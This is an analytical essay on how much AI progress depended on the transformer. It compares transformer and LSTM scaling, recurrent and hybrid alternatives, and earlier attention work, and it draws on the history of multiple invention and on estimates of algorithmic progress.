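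The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it measures only how well a straight line fits the team's runs. For a wider test, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. They had estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from the LSTM to the methods of 2023, which include the transformer and several later improvements. In the test, that estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The 352-fold gain from the transformer alone is part of the total and presumably accounts for most of its uncertainty.

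Other researchers have found that changing a network's design hardly alters the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* and a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues as examples. If the LSTM's curve eventually ran parallel to the transformer's, the gap would stop growing. An LSTM would always need more compute to match a transformer, but it could keep improving with scale.

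A bigger problem is that the extrapolation assumes a much larger LSTM would still have one layer, and nobody would build such a network. A single layer was a reasonable choice for the team's experiments, because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tested. But Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. By that ratio, one or two layers is about right for the widest LSTM trained on text, which had 384 units, and a much larger one should have many more.

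Most of the small LSTMs' parameters were also in the vocabulary table. In the largest LSTM, the table held 384 numbers for each of 50,257 possible tokens, or 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters, which left about 1.2 million for the recurrent network. The largest transformer, by contrast, had sixteen layers with roughly 16 million parameters outside its vocabulary table. It is hard to know whether the LSTMs would keep the same slope once the vocabulary table became a small part of the model.

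The LSTM might also improve with better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and note that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well. They acknowledge that similar effort on LSTMs might find settings that narrow the gap or change the LSTM's exponent. The same imbalance in research effort made it hard to interpret the absence of a better recurrent network in 2021.

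The experimental settings could bias the result in either direction. Sequences of 128 tokens favour the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs do well early in a context and fall behind later, so the gap could be wider on longer texts. But the LSTM's training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder for the model to learn connections between words further apart.

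The baseline also lacks the attention that LSTM translation systems had used since 2014. It therefore represents a world without any attention, which is a bigger setback than a world where nobody thinks of relying on self-attention alone. The omission could matter a great deal on long texts.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. They did not train an LSTM, but divided the training compute that the 2017 paper lists for two convolutional ensembles by the compute it lists for its transformers. Comparing with ensembles inflates the gain, as it did in the 2021 dispute, so the estimate's rough agreement with the 77 times that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2017 is probably a coincidence.

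Sanderson and colleagues trained transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters to test smaller changes in design. Two less resource-intensive forms of attention made the smaller model clearly less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no change. They made the larger model only slightly less efficient, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. This fits the idea that a method's value can depend on scale, although two sizes are too few to show a trend.

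It is fairly safe to conclude that a plain LSTM needs more compute than a transformer to model text equally well, and that the gap grows with scale, at least over the range tested. The gap of six to eight times at 10¹⁶ FLOP is close to a direct measurement, but a gap in the hundreds is a projection that assumes nobody would have improved the LSTM for years. Newer recurrent networks give good reason to doubt that assumption.

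### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Most newer recurrent designs avoid the LSTM's step-by-step training by making the state update linear, so each token only multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another.

Suppose one token changes the state from $h$ to $2h + 1$ and the next changes it from $h$ to $3h + 4$. Together they change it to $3(2h + 1) + 4$, or $6h + 7$. This rule has the same form as the first two, and a chip can compute it before $h$ is available. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps one after another. This technique, called a parallel scan, dates from the 1980s. It doesn't work directly on an LSTM, whose update passes the old state through curved functions that don't keep the same simple form when combined.

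Mamba, a family of models introduced in 2023, uses linear updates of this kind. The parameters of each update depend on the current token, so the network can learn what to keep in its state and what to discard.

*ParaRNN*, a paper from Apple, describes a way to keep the LSTM's nonlinear update. The method starts with a guess for every hidden state in a text, then corrects all the guesses together using Newton's method, which solves a nonlinear equation through a series of linear approximations. Each round of corrections is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute it. Three rounds were enough for every network tested. The 7-billion-parameter versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative, predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-type models of similar size.

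To reduce the compute needed for the corrections, the Apple team simplified the connections inside the hidden state, so their LSTMs differed slightly from those of 2017. They are still similar enough to cast serious doubt on the 2021 claim that LSTMs stop making good use of compute beyond about 100 million parameters. The difficulty of engineering large LSTMs may have held them back as much as any limit on what they can learn.

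### Attention with a fixed memory

Other designs, known as linear attention, keep the queries, keys and values of attention but drop the softmax function. Without softmax, a network no longer has to store every earlier key and value. It can instead multiply each value by its key to form a small matrix and add that matrix to a running total, $S$. To look something up, it multiplies $S$ by a query. Linear attention is therefore also a recurrent network, with $S$ as its hidden state.

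The earlier example of "The bank flooded" shows that nothing else changes. Adding up the products of the three values and keys gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $S$ by the query (1, 0, 1, 2) gives (2, 10). Scoring each word against the query gives 0, 2 and 4, and adding up the words' values weighted by those scores gives the same answer. But $S$ would still have only eight numbers after a million words.

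However, everything in $S$ overlaps, so old entries blur new ones. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, deals with this at each token by fading the whole matrix slightly, erasing part of whatever it had stored under a similar key, and then writing the new value. The xLSTM's parallel variant also stores values under keys in a matrix and uses LSTM-like gates to control what stays. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) groups Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, another recurrent language model, together as linear attention.

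Replacing full attention can save a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, in their setup, one full attention layer stores 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte for a text of any length.

### Recurrent networks at scale

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest like-for-like comparison of a purely recurrent design with the transformer. It covers 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. Both kinds of model were trained on the same text with the same recipe, and the compute totals included attention operations, which the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out.

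The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. The range includes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues project that a plain LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute as a transformer. Recurrence itself can't be the cause of that projected gap, because the xLSTM is also recurrent.

Beck and colleagues attribute the xLSTM's advantage mostly to its lower compute needs. Models of the same size performed about equally well when each design made the best use of its compute budget. But the xLSTM needs less compute than attention to combine information across a text, so the same budget can train a larger model. Its advantage should therefore grow with the length of the text. Most of these experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Kaplan and colleagues in 2020.

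There are reasons for caution. Several members of the team work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and the team based the training recipe on one that had worked for xLSTM. Llama 2's design was also two years old by then. Most importantly, the team measured only the loss, and a recurrent network can have a good average loss but still fail at particular tasks.

Exact recall is the best-known example. A state with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a fixed number of texts, so it must lose some details of a long enough text. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier findings that recurrent networks, including those with linear updates, struggle for this reason to copy text and retrieve facts from it. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also reports that linear attention matches full attention on most tasks but does worse at retrieval. The same weakness showed up in 2020 on the later tokens of a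 context. Better designs have reduced its effect on the average loss without removing the weakness itself.

### Mixing recurrence with attention

Many developers now combine full and linear attention in hybrid models. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines a hybrid as a model that keeps full attention in some layers and uses linear attention in the rest. The linear layers do most of the processing with less compute, and the full-attention layers can look up any earlier token.

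Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested this by rebuilding Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of its layers used full attention, and the rest used attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens. The team replaced the limited-attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept nearly everything else the same. They trained the new model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the amount used to train GPT-3.

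The hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it reached the same score with 49% fewer. These reductions are equivalent to a compute gain of about 1.5 times on loss and 2 times on MMLU. Results on other tests were mixed. After the main stage of training, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind in programming (17.1 to 19.6). A further stage of training on selected data put it slightly ahead in programming too, but the team had changed some of the data and settings for that stage, so that comparison isolates the effect of the architecture less well.

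On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that lead came from a different way of handling word positions, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. It was slightly worse than Olmo 3 on texts of 4,000 tokens.

A hybrid needs little full attention. *Every Attention Matters* fitted scaling curves for several mixtures of linear and full attention layers. All the mixtures had a lower loss than full attention alone, and seven linear layers for each full one worked well at large budgets. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), one of the best models with 1.3 billion parameters had 24 linear layers for each full one. It also found that the best linear design on its own was not always the best in a hybrid, so researchers can't easily pick the best hybrid by testing its parts separately.

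Theoretical results also differ on how much the linear layers add. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* is less favourable, finding that even exponentially more linear layers add only marginally to what the full-attention layers can do. The two results needn't conflict, since such proofs concern particular problems and are weak evidence about average performance on text. Together with the evidence on recall, though, the less favourable result suggests that attention would have been hard to replace completely.

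Hybrids have moved beyond research. Merrill and colleagues list models from Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen team and Kimi. Some have up to 9 billion parameters active for each token, and some were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens of text. But they say developers haven't agreed on whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

### Could researchers have found these designs without the transformer?

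The people who built these models had studied transformers for years, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have built them in a world without transformers. Gated DeltaNet uses queries, keys and values, as transformers do. The xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with simple feed-forward layers in the same pattern as a transformer. Olmo Hybrid is a transformer with some of its layers replaced. All of them also depend on what developers learned from transformers about data, tuning and the benefits of scale. Without evidence of those benefits, few people would have paid to train a recurrent network with 7 billion parameters.

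The search also took a long time. By mid-2023 researchers had proposed dozens of substitutes for full attention that needed less compute, and none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. They knew exactly what they were trying to match, which researchers in a world without the transformer would not have known.

But some of the important ingredients predate the transformer. Parallel scans and Newton's method are far older. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady size, dates from 2016, and Sanderson and colleagues note that its inventors used it to cut an LSTM's training steps by about 40%. Reversing four later refinements barely changed the retro transformer's scaling exponent, which suggests that a recurrent network might also have scaled well without them, although nobody has tested this.

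Without the transformer, a new recurrent network would only have had to beat the LSTM. Many ideas that looked like failures next to a transformer might then have looked like progress.

Hybrids are also fairly close to what researchers were building in 2016, when they added attention to recurrent networks. If nobody had dropped the recurrence, the obvious next step would have been to make the recurrent part faster, which would have led towards something like Olmo Hybrid. It seems more likely than not that a well-funded field would eventually have built such a model, but these experiments can't show how long it would have taken.

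None of these teams ran the best test of the question, which would be to train an LSTM with attention and as many layers as it needs, retuning it at each size and using only methods known by June 2017. Runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP would extend the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues to almost a thousand times as much compute. Beck and colleagues used about 3,000 times 10²⁰ FLOP in total to train their 672 models, so the test would take a modest amount of compute for a laboratory.

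## Who else was close to inventing it

Researchers at another organisation might have invented the transformer a little later, rather than settling for a hybrid. By June 2017 researchers had published most of its parts, and Facebook had a translation system that was missing little except self-attention.

### The parts that were already public

Bahdanau and colleagues, who used attention for translation in 2014, credit a 2013 paper by Graves with a similar method for generating handwriting. In Graves's method, the network's focus could only move forwards along the text, but a translator has to move back and forth because languages order words differently. The team's own method had to weigh every source word at each step, which they considered a drawback. They found it acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but saw it as a possible obstacle in other tasks. Self-attention requires even more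 comparisons, so in 2014 it would have looked like the wrong direction to anyone worried about the amount of computation.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) used attention to answer questions about a set of stored sentences. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (2021) sets out the calculation. The network turns the question into a vector $u$ and each stored sentence into two vectors, $m_i$ and $c_i$. It then computes

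$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u^{T}m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

and passes $o + u$ to the next layer, which searches the memory again. In the transformer's vocabulary, $u$ is a query, the $m_i$ are keys and the $c_i$ are values. Adding $u$ back in is a residual connection, a shortcut that the transformer also places around each of its layers. If the question is where the milk is, one layer might pick out "John put down the milk" and the next "John is in the kitchen".

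Much of the transformer's arithmetic therefore existed by March 2015, but in this design only the question's vector changed from layer to layer, and the stored sentences never attended to each other. At language modelling, the design slightly outperformed tuned LSTMs of comparable complexity, and adding layers helped, which in hindsight was a strong hint of the approach's potential. The paper warned in its conclusion that this kind of lookup might not scale to larger memories.

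A year before the transformer, Parikh, Täckström and two colleagues, all at Google, described a network that used attention without recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). One of the four, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper. The network judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It used attention to match words across the two sentences, compared the matches and added up the results. On the standard test it was right 86.3% of the time with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy as an LSTM-based network with 3.4 million. An optional self-attention layer, which let the words within each sentence attend to each other, raised the accuracy to 86.8%.

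However, the network had only one such layer, and it classified pairs of sentences instead of generating text. It also used very little information about word order. The optional layer adjusted its weights for the distance between words but treated all distances above ten alike. One test sentence described horses pulling a carriage that held people and a dog. With or without the optional layer, the network wrongly classified this as implying that horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. A competing LSTM-based model got this right.

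Lin, Feng and colleagues at IBM and the University of Montreal put self-attention on top of an LSTM in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017). They wanted several summaries of a sentence, each focusing on a different part, so they computed several sets of attention weights side by side, much like the transformer's heads. They suspected that carrying meaning through every step of a recurrent network was "relatively hard and not necessary", but they kept the LSTM.

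Lin and colleagues' self-attention also did less than the name suggests. It scored each word with the same learned weights, without comparing words directly, and used the scores to condense the sentence. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) later distinguished self-attention that rewrites every word's vector from self-attention that, like theirs, only pools the words into a summary. Lin and colleagues also mention that Li and co-workers had proposed the same mechanism for answering factual questions at about the same time. This is direct evidence that two groups converged, but only on the pooling kind.

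The nearest complete system came from Facebook in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) shared the Google team's complaint about recurrence, and in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* they replaced it with convolutions, which can also train in parallel. Their system added a position code to each word's vector, used residual connections, hid later words from the decoder, and computed dot-product attention to the source in every decoder layer. It outscored Google's LSTM system by 0.5 BLEU translating into German and 1.6 into French, and was about ten times as fast.

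Within a sentence, though, words could influence each other only through sliding filters. Six layers of five-word filters cover just 25 words. Vaswani and colleagues point out that in the Facebook design, the number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them, while with self-attention it stays constant.

### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, proposed a much older candidate, the fast weight network, in the early 1990s. At each step of a sequence, a slow-learning network produces two patterns. The program multiplies them and adds the product to the weights of a second network, which therefore change quickly. The second network acts as a memory of what the first has processed.

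This is the same procedure as the running total $S$ in linear attention, with the two patterns as key and value. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) sets out the equivalence. On a web page, Schmidhuber dates the idea to 26 March 1991 and compares it to "today's Transformer variants". *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) still discusses the two together.

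The claim is sound, and Schmidhuber's interest in it matters little because anyone can check the algebra. However, it applies only to variants of the transformer. Fast weight networks match linear attention, not the softmax attention used in the 2017 transformer. The early networks also updated their memory one step at a time and were tiny by later standards.

Twenty-six years passed between the two designs. In 1991 nobody had the chips or the text to discover what such a network could do at scale, so the gap is weak evidence of how long a rival would have needed in 2017. But it shows that somebody can publish a central idea without a field forming around it. Schlag and Schmidhuber were still working on the idea in December 2017, when they presented a gated version at a workshop, so at least one group outside Google was exploring a related approach.

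### What nobody had put together

The table compares these works with the finished transformer.

| Work | Softmax attention | Compares words of the same text with each other | No word-by-word recurrence | Several layers of attention | Writes text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weight networks (early 1990s) | No | In effect, through a fixed-size memory | No | No | No |
| Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
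| *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Predicts the next word |
| Parikh and colleagues (2016) | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues (2017) | Yes | No, only pools them | No | No | No |
| Gehring and colleagues (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Facebook system lacked one of these five features, which Parikh and colleagues had published eleven months earlier. Anyone who read both papers could in principle have combined their ideas.

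The rows aren't independent, though. Uszkoreit worked on both the 2016 network and the transformer, so the 2016 paper is evidence of how far Google had got, but not of what its rivals were planning. The evidence that someone else was close comes mostly from Facebook, which had a strong translation team, the same goal and a nearly complete system. But Gehring and colleagues had just set records with convolutions, so they had less reason to look for a replacement.

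### A short step or a long search

Christiano's summary of the transformer as an LSTM with attention, minus the LSTM, fits the table fairly well, but it leaves out that something had to replace the LSTM. In the 2014 translator, the recurrent network gave each source word's vector information about the rest of the sentence. Without it, each vector would represent only the word itself, with no context. The simpler version of the 2016 network had no replacement, and it ignored word order completely. Facebook used convolutions as the replacement, and Google used self-attention.

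The people who took this step remember the process as long and uncertain. Uszkoreit recalls thinking about self-attention from around 2014. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors preferred to use their small network in Google's products, and he couldn't interest them in developing the idea further. He then suggested self-attention over lunch to Illia Polosukhin, who needed a way to answer search questions within milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani, who worked in the next building and wanted a big project, heard about the idea and joined them.

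Colleagues were sceptical, including Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist. Llion Jones, a teammate, says in a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives that removing recurrence "sounded mad". Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez were working separately on the same problem and merged their project with the team's.

Even then, according to Uszkoreit, the new model only matched the best alternatives and didn't beat the LSTM. Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most experienced engineers, happened to overhear a conversation about it in a corridor. He joined the project, rewrote the code himself and got much better results. The team then spent weeks adding and removing components in many combinations. Gomez remembers puzzling over strange behaviour caused by forgetting to mask later words.

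These accounts were given years after the work became famous, and such stories tend to gain lucky meetings and doubting colleagues. One account dates the lunch to 2016, while the Bloomberg column dates it to 2017. But a footnote in the 2017 paper, written before anyone knew how important the work was, supports much of the story. It credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, credits Shazeer with scaling the scores, using several heads and designing the position code, and mentions "countless" model variants.

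The lucky meetings probably matter less than they seem to. Shazeer already disliked recurrent networks, and Kaiser and Gomez were already looking for a substitute. Many people in two neighbouring buildings wanted to solve the same problem, so some of them would have talked sooner or later, and a different meeting might have produced a similar team.

The plateau before Shazeer joined is stronger evidence that the transformer would have been hard to reinvent. A rival might have had the same idea, built a version that only matched an LSTM, and dropped it. The later comparison with RNMT+ showed that much of a translation system's score depended on training techniques. So Christiano may be right that the idea was a short step away, but a convincing version took much longer, as the participants say. Google needed a year to get from the 2016 network to the transformer, even with the idea's main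 advocate on the team throughout.

### How much is hindsight?

Gwern's tutorial outline, *You Could've Invented Transformers*, helps test how obvious the route to the transformer was. If researchers had all of the outline's intermediate steps by 2017, the transformer might have been a natural next one.

Two of the most important steps in the outline came after the transformer. The first is MLP-Mixer, published in 2021, in which every word influences every other through weights that stay fixed after training. The second is dynamic convolutions, published in 2019, whose weights depend on the words but cover only a small window. Self-attention combines the advantages of both, with weights that depend on the words and cover the whole text. The 2021 commenter who predicted stagnation without transformers, apparently Gwern himself, had noted that people seemed to reach designs like MLP-Mixer by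 asking how much of a transformer they could remove. Part of the outline's path to the transformer therefore depends on already having one.

The outline also misleads in the other direction. Researchers had in fact largely taken its trickiest step, to queries, keys and values, by a different route. They began by matching words between languages in 2014, and by 2016 they were matching words within a sentence. The remaining difficulty in 2017 was more in stacking these layers and getting them to train well. Normalisation helps with this, and the outline treats it as a matter of testing what works, but that testing took the Google team months.

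The table of ingredients has a similar bias, because its columns come from the finished design. In May 2017 there were dozens of promising components, and nobody knew which five would matter. Lin and colleagues highlighted in their abstract a penalty that stopped their sets of attention weights from becoming too alike, and Gehring and colleagues attached gates to their convolutions, but the transformer used neither.

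### How often inventions have several inventors

Research on other inventions gives some idea of how often someone else was close to inventing the same thing. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases from histories of science and technology in which several people independently made the same discovery or invention. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary elements, an invention depends little on any particular person.

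Their list can't show how common such cases are, since it contains no inventions with a single inventor. Historians will also find more duplicates if they describe inventions broadly than if they require the details to match. For example, Facebook and Google both invented translation without recurrence within a month of each other, but only Google invented the transformer.

In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. In 179 cases two people or groups made the discovery, in 51 three did, in 17 four did, and in the other 17 five or more did. About a fifth of the cases fell within one year, but in about a third the discoveries were ten or more years apart. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas and argued that even discoveries with one known discoverer are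 potential multiples. He reasoned that others stop working on a problem when they read that somebody has solved it, so their half-finished work never appears in the record. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any missing duplicate can be attributed to publication of the first discovery.

One can estimate the missing cases with a simple model, as the psychologist Dean Simonton did in later work. Suppose the number of independent discoverers of each idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with mean $\mu$. The ratio of triple to double discoveries should then be $\mu/3$. Merton counted 51 triples and 179 doubles, a ratio of 0.285, so $\mu$ is about 0.85. The model then implies that 43% of ideas have no discoverer, 36% have one, and 21% have two or more. Of the ideas that somebody finds, about 37% would have more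 than one discoverer.

That figure is far from "inevitable", and the model also fits the data poorly. It predicts about two discoveries with five or more discoverers for every 179 doubles, but Merton counted 17. Some ideas are evidently much easier to find than others, although historians may also notice crowded cases more readily. The average is therefore a poor guide to the transformer unless we know how easy it was to find. The amount of closely related work before June 2017 suggests it was one of the easier ones.

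Newer studies use larger and more systematic records. In *Idea Twins*, Michaël Bikard (2020) searched for papers that appeared at nearly the same time and that later authors repeatedly cite side by side for the same finding. This method doesn't rely on historians' memories, but it misses anyone who gave up before publishing. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) largely solve that problem by studying biologists who map the structures of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so the records include teams that were about to be beaten to publication. The beaten teams were only slightly less likely to publish, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations.

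Teams that were beaten to a discovery may be harder to find in AI than in biology. Two biologists mapping the same protein know what they are looking for, and the second result still has some value as confirmation. In 2017 AI researchers had no agreed goal of replacing recurrence with self-attention, and a team with a half-working version could abandon it and download Google's code. The absence of a second transformer paper that summer is therefore only weak evidence that nobody else was working on one. There is no database of unpublished experiments at Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI that would settle the question.

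### A secret invention at GCHQ

A secret invention can show how long rivals would have taken without help, because they can't read about it as they could a published one. The best-documented example is public-key cryptography, which staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed several years before anyone outside did.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. But his argument relied on impossibly large tables, and for more than three years he and his colleagues failed to find a practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and almost at once found a solution that relied on the difficulty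 of factoring large numbers. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap.

GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method for agreeing on keys in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977, and it became known as RSA.

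| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method based on factoring | 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a secret key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had also worked out a way to agree on keys in 1974, so there were several inventors even outside GCHQ. The case also shows how much it helps to know what to look for. GCHQ took over three years to get from Ellis's principle to a practical method, while the RSA team took less than a year after Diffie and Hellman published the question.

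The lag would probably have been shorter for the transformer. Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas in 2017 several large companies were competing at translation and publishing their methods. GCHQ also didn't sell anything based on its discovery. A company that used a secret transformer in its products would have shown rivals that better translation was possible, even without revealing how.

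Other differences suggest that a rival would have taken longer to invent the transformer. A mathematician can check on paper that a cipher decrypts its own messages, but only experiments could show that self-attention would beat an LSTM, and the Google team's early versions didn't beat one. A rival would have needed the idea, the computing power and enough patience to continue through disappointing results.

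The known cases probably make reinvention look quicker than it usually is. People tell the GCHQ story because outsiders made the same invention and the agency eventually opened its files. If an organisation has kept an invention secret and nobody has rediscovered it, there is no lag to measure yet.

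## How many years a missing or late transformer would have cost

Outsiders took between two and six years to match what GCHQ had invented in secret. A similar delay in inventing the transformer would not necessarily have set AI back by as many years. Other methods were improving, chips were getting cheaper, and developers could have made up some of the lost performance by spending more on training. Estimating the setback requires knowing how much compute the transformer saved and how fast the field could have closed the gap without it.

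### An estimate from published models

Besides running experiments, researchers can compare published models. The main study of this kind is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI. They released a first version in March 2024 and presented a revised one at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

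The team collected results for about 400 language models on three standard sets of test text. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then fitted an equation to predict the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{p}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{q}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens of training text, and $t$ is the number of years since a reference date. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited text. The exponentials represent progress in methods. If $g_D$ were 0.7, for example, each token would be worth about as much as two tokens the year before. The fit determines the rates of progress, the exponents $p$ and $q$, and the constants $A$ and $B$.

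Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this equation and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. With their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A trend of about that speed from 2014 to 2023 amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data.

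To isolate the transformer's effect, they multiplied the predicted loss by a constant for transformers and estimated that constant from the data. The sample had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The transformers' loss was 4.6% lower than the equation would otherwise predict for their size, training text and date. Because loss falls very slowly with compute in the fitted equation, another design would need 7.2 times as much compute to close that gap, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

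Successive gains multiply, so the team compared logarithms to find the transformer's share of the total:

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20{,}000} \approx 0.20$$

A fifth of nine years is 1.8 years, which Ho and colleagues describe as "nearly two years of algorithmic progress". The same calculation gives 1.1 and 3.5 years for the ends of the interval.

The equation can't show whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because it gives every design the same exponents. The estimated gain is therefore almost constant, at 6.6 for 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which the LSTM and the transformer had different exponents, imply a gain in the hundreds at the larger scales. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the equation with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These fitted almost as well as the preferred version, so the data are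 too noisy to show which version is right. The figure for 10²⁵ FLOP is also an extrapolation, because about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP.

The team also estimated the rate of progress from non-transformer designs alone, which is close to a direct test of a world without transformers. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the whole sample. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are compatible with anything from rapid progress to decline.

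### Seven times or sixty times?

Gundlach and colleagues write that the same study attributes a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and they compare this with their own estimate of a 77-fold gain at the compute typical of 2017. But the study's first version gives a 7.2-fold gain, and the NeurIPS version gives 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. A 60-fold gain is outside the intervals in both versions. The NeurIPS version also raises the transformer's share of progress to 23%, or about 2.1 years, although its text still says "nearly two".

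The figure of 60 probably comes from an earlier result that both versions quote. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to translate equally well from English to French. The 2014 system had no attention, so the saving reflects everything translation researchers learned in those three years, including attention, not just the transformer.

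If only the transformer is removed, the study's estimate is therefore seven to ten. It no longer appears to agree with the 77 from training experiments, partly because those experiments used an LSTM without attention.

### How fast was everything else improving?

The estimate of "nearly two years" also depends on the field's average rate of progress. If methods improved more slowly than Ho and colleagues think, a sevenfold gain equals more years of progress.

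Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that their equation gives all developers in a given year equally good methods. In reality some are ahead of others. He adds a hidden term $\varepsilon$ for how far a developer's methods are ahead of the year's average. If the amount of text is the only limit on performance, the equation becomes

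$$\ln L = \ln B - q\ln D - q\,g_D t - q\,\varepsilon$$

If the developers with the best methods also gather the most text, anyone who fits the equation without $\varepsilon$ will attribute all of their advantage to the text, $D$, including the part that comes from their methods. The estimate of $q$ will then be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The errors reverse if the best developers use less text. Whitfill gives the example of a company whose methods are so good that it can lead with a modest dataset and has no reason to collect a bigger one. He thinks it is hard to know which case is more common.

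The estimated rate of progress may be too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent $q$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by $q$, so the smaller value could overstate it about ninefold. Taken literally, this correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the gain over nine years from 22,000-fold to threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of compute in their data may explain the difference.

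Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes. When he set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, the method estimated it at 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers' methods vary, but the bias could be large in either direction.

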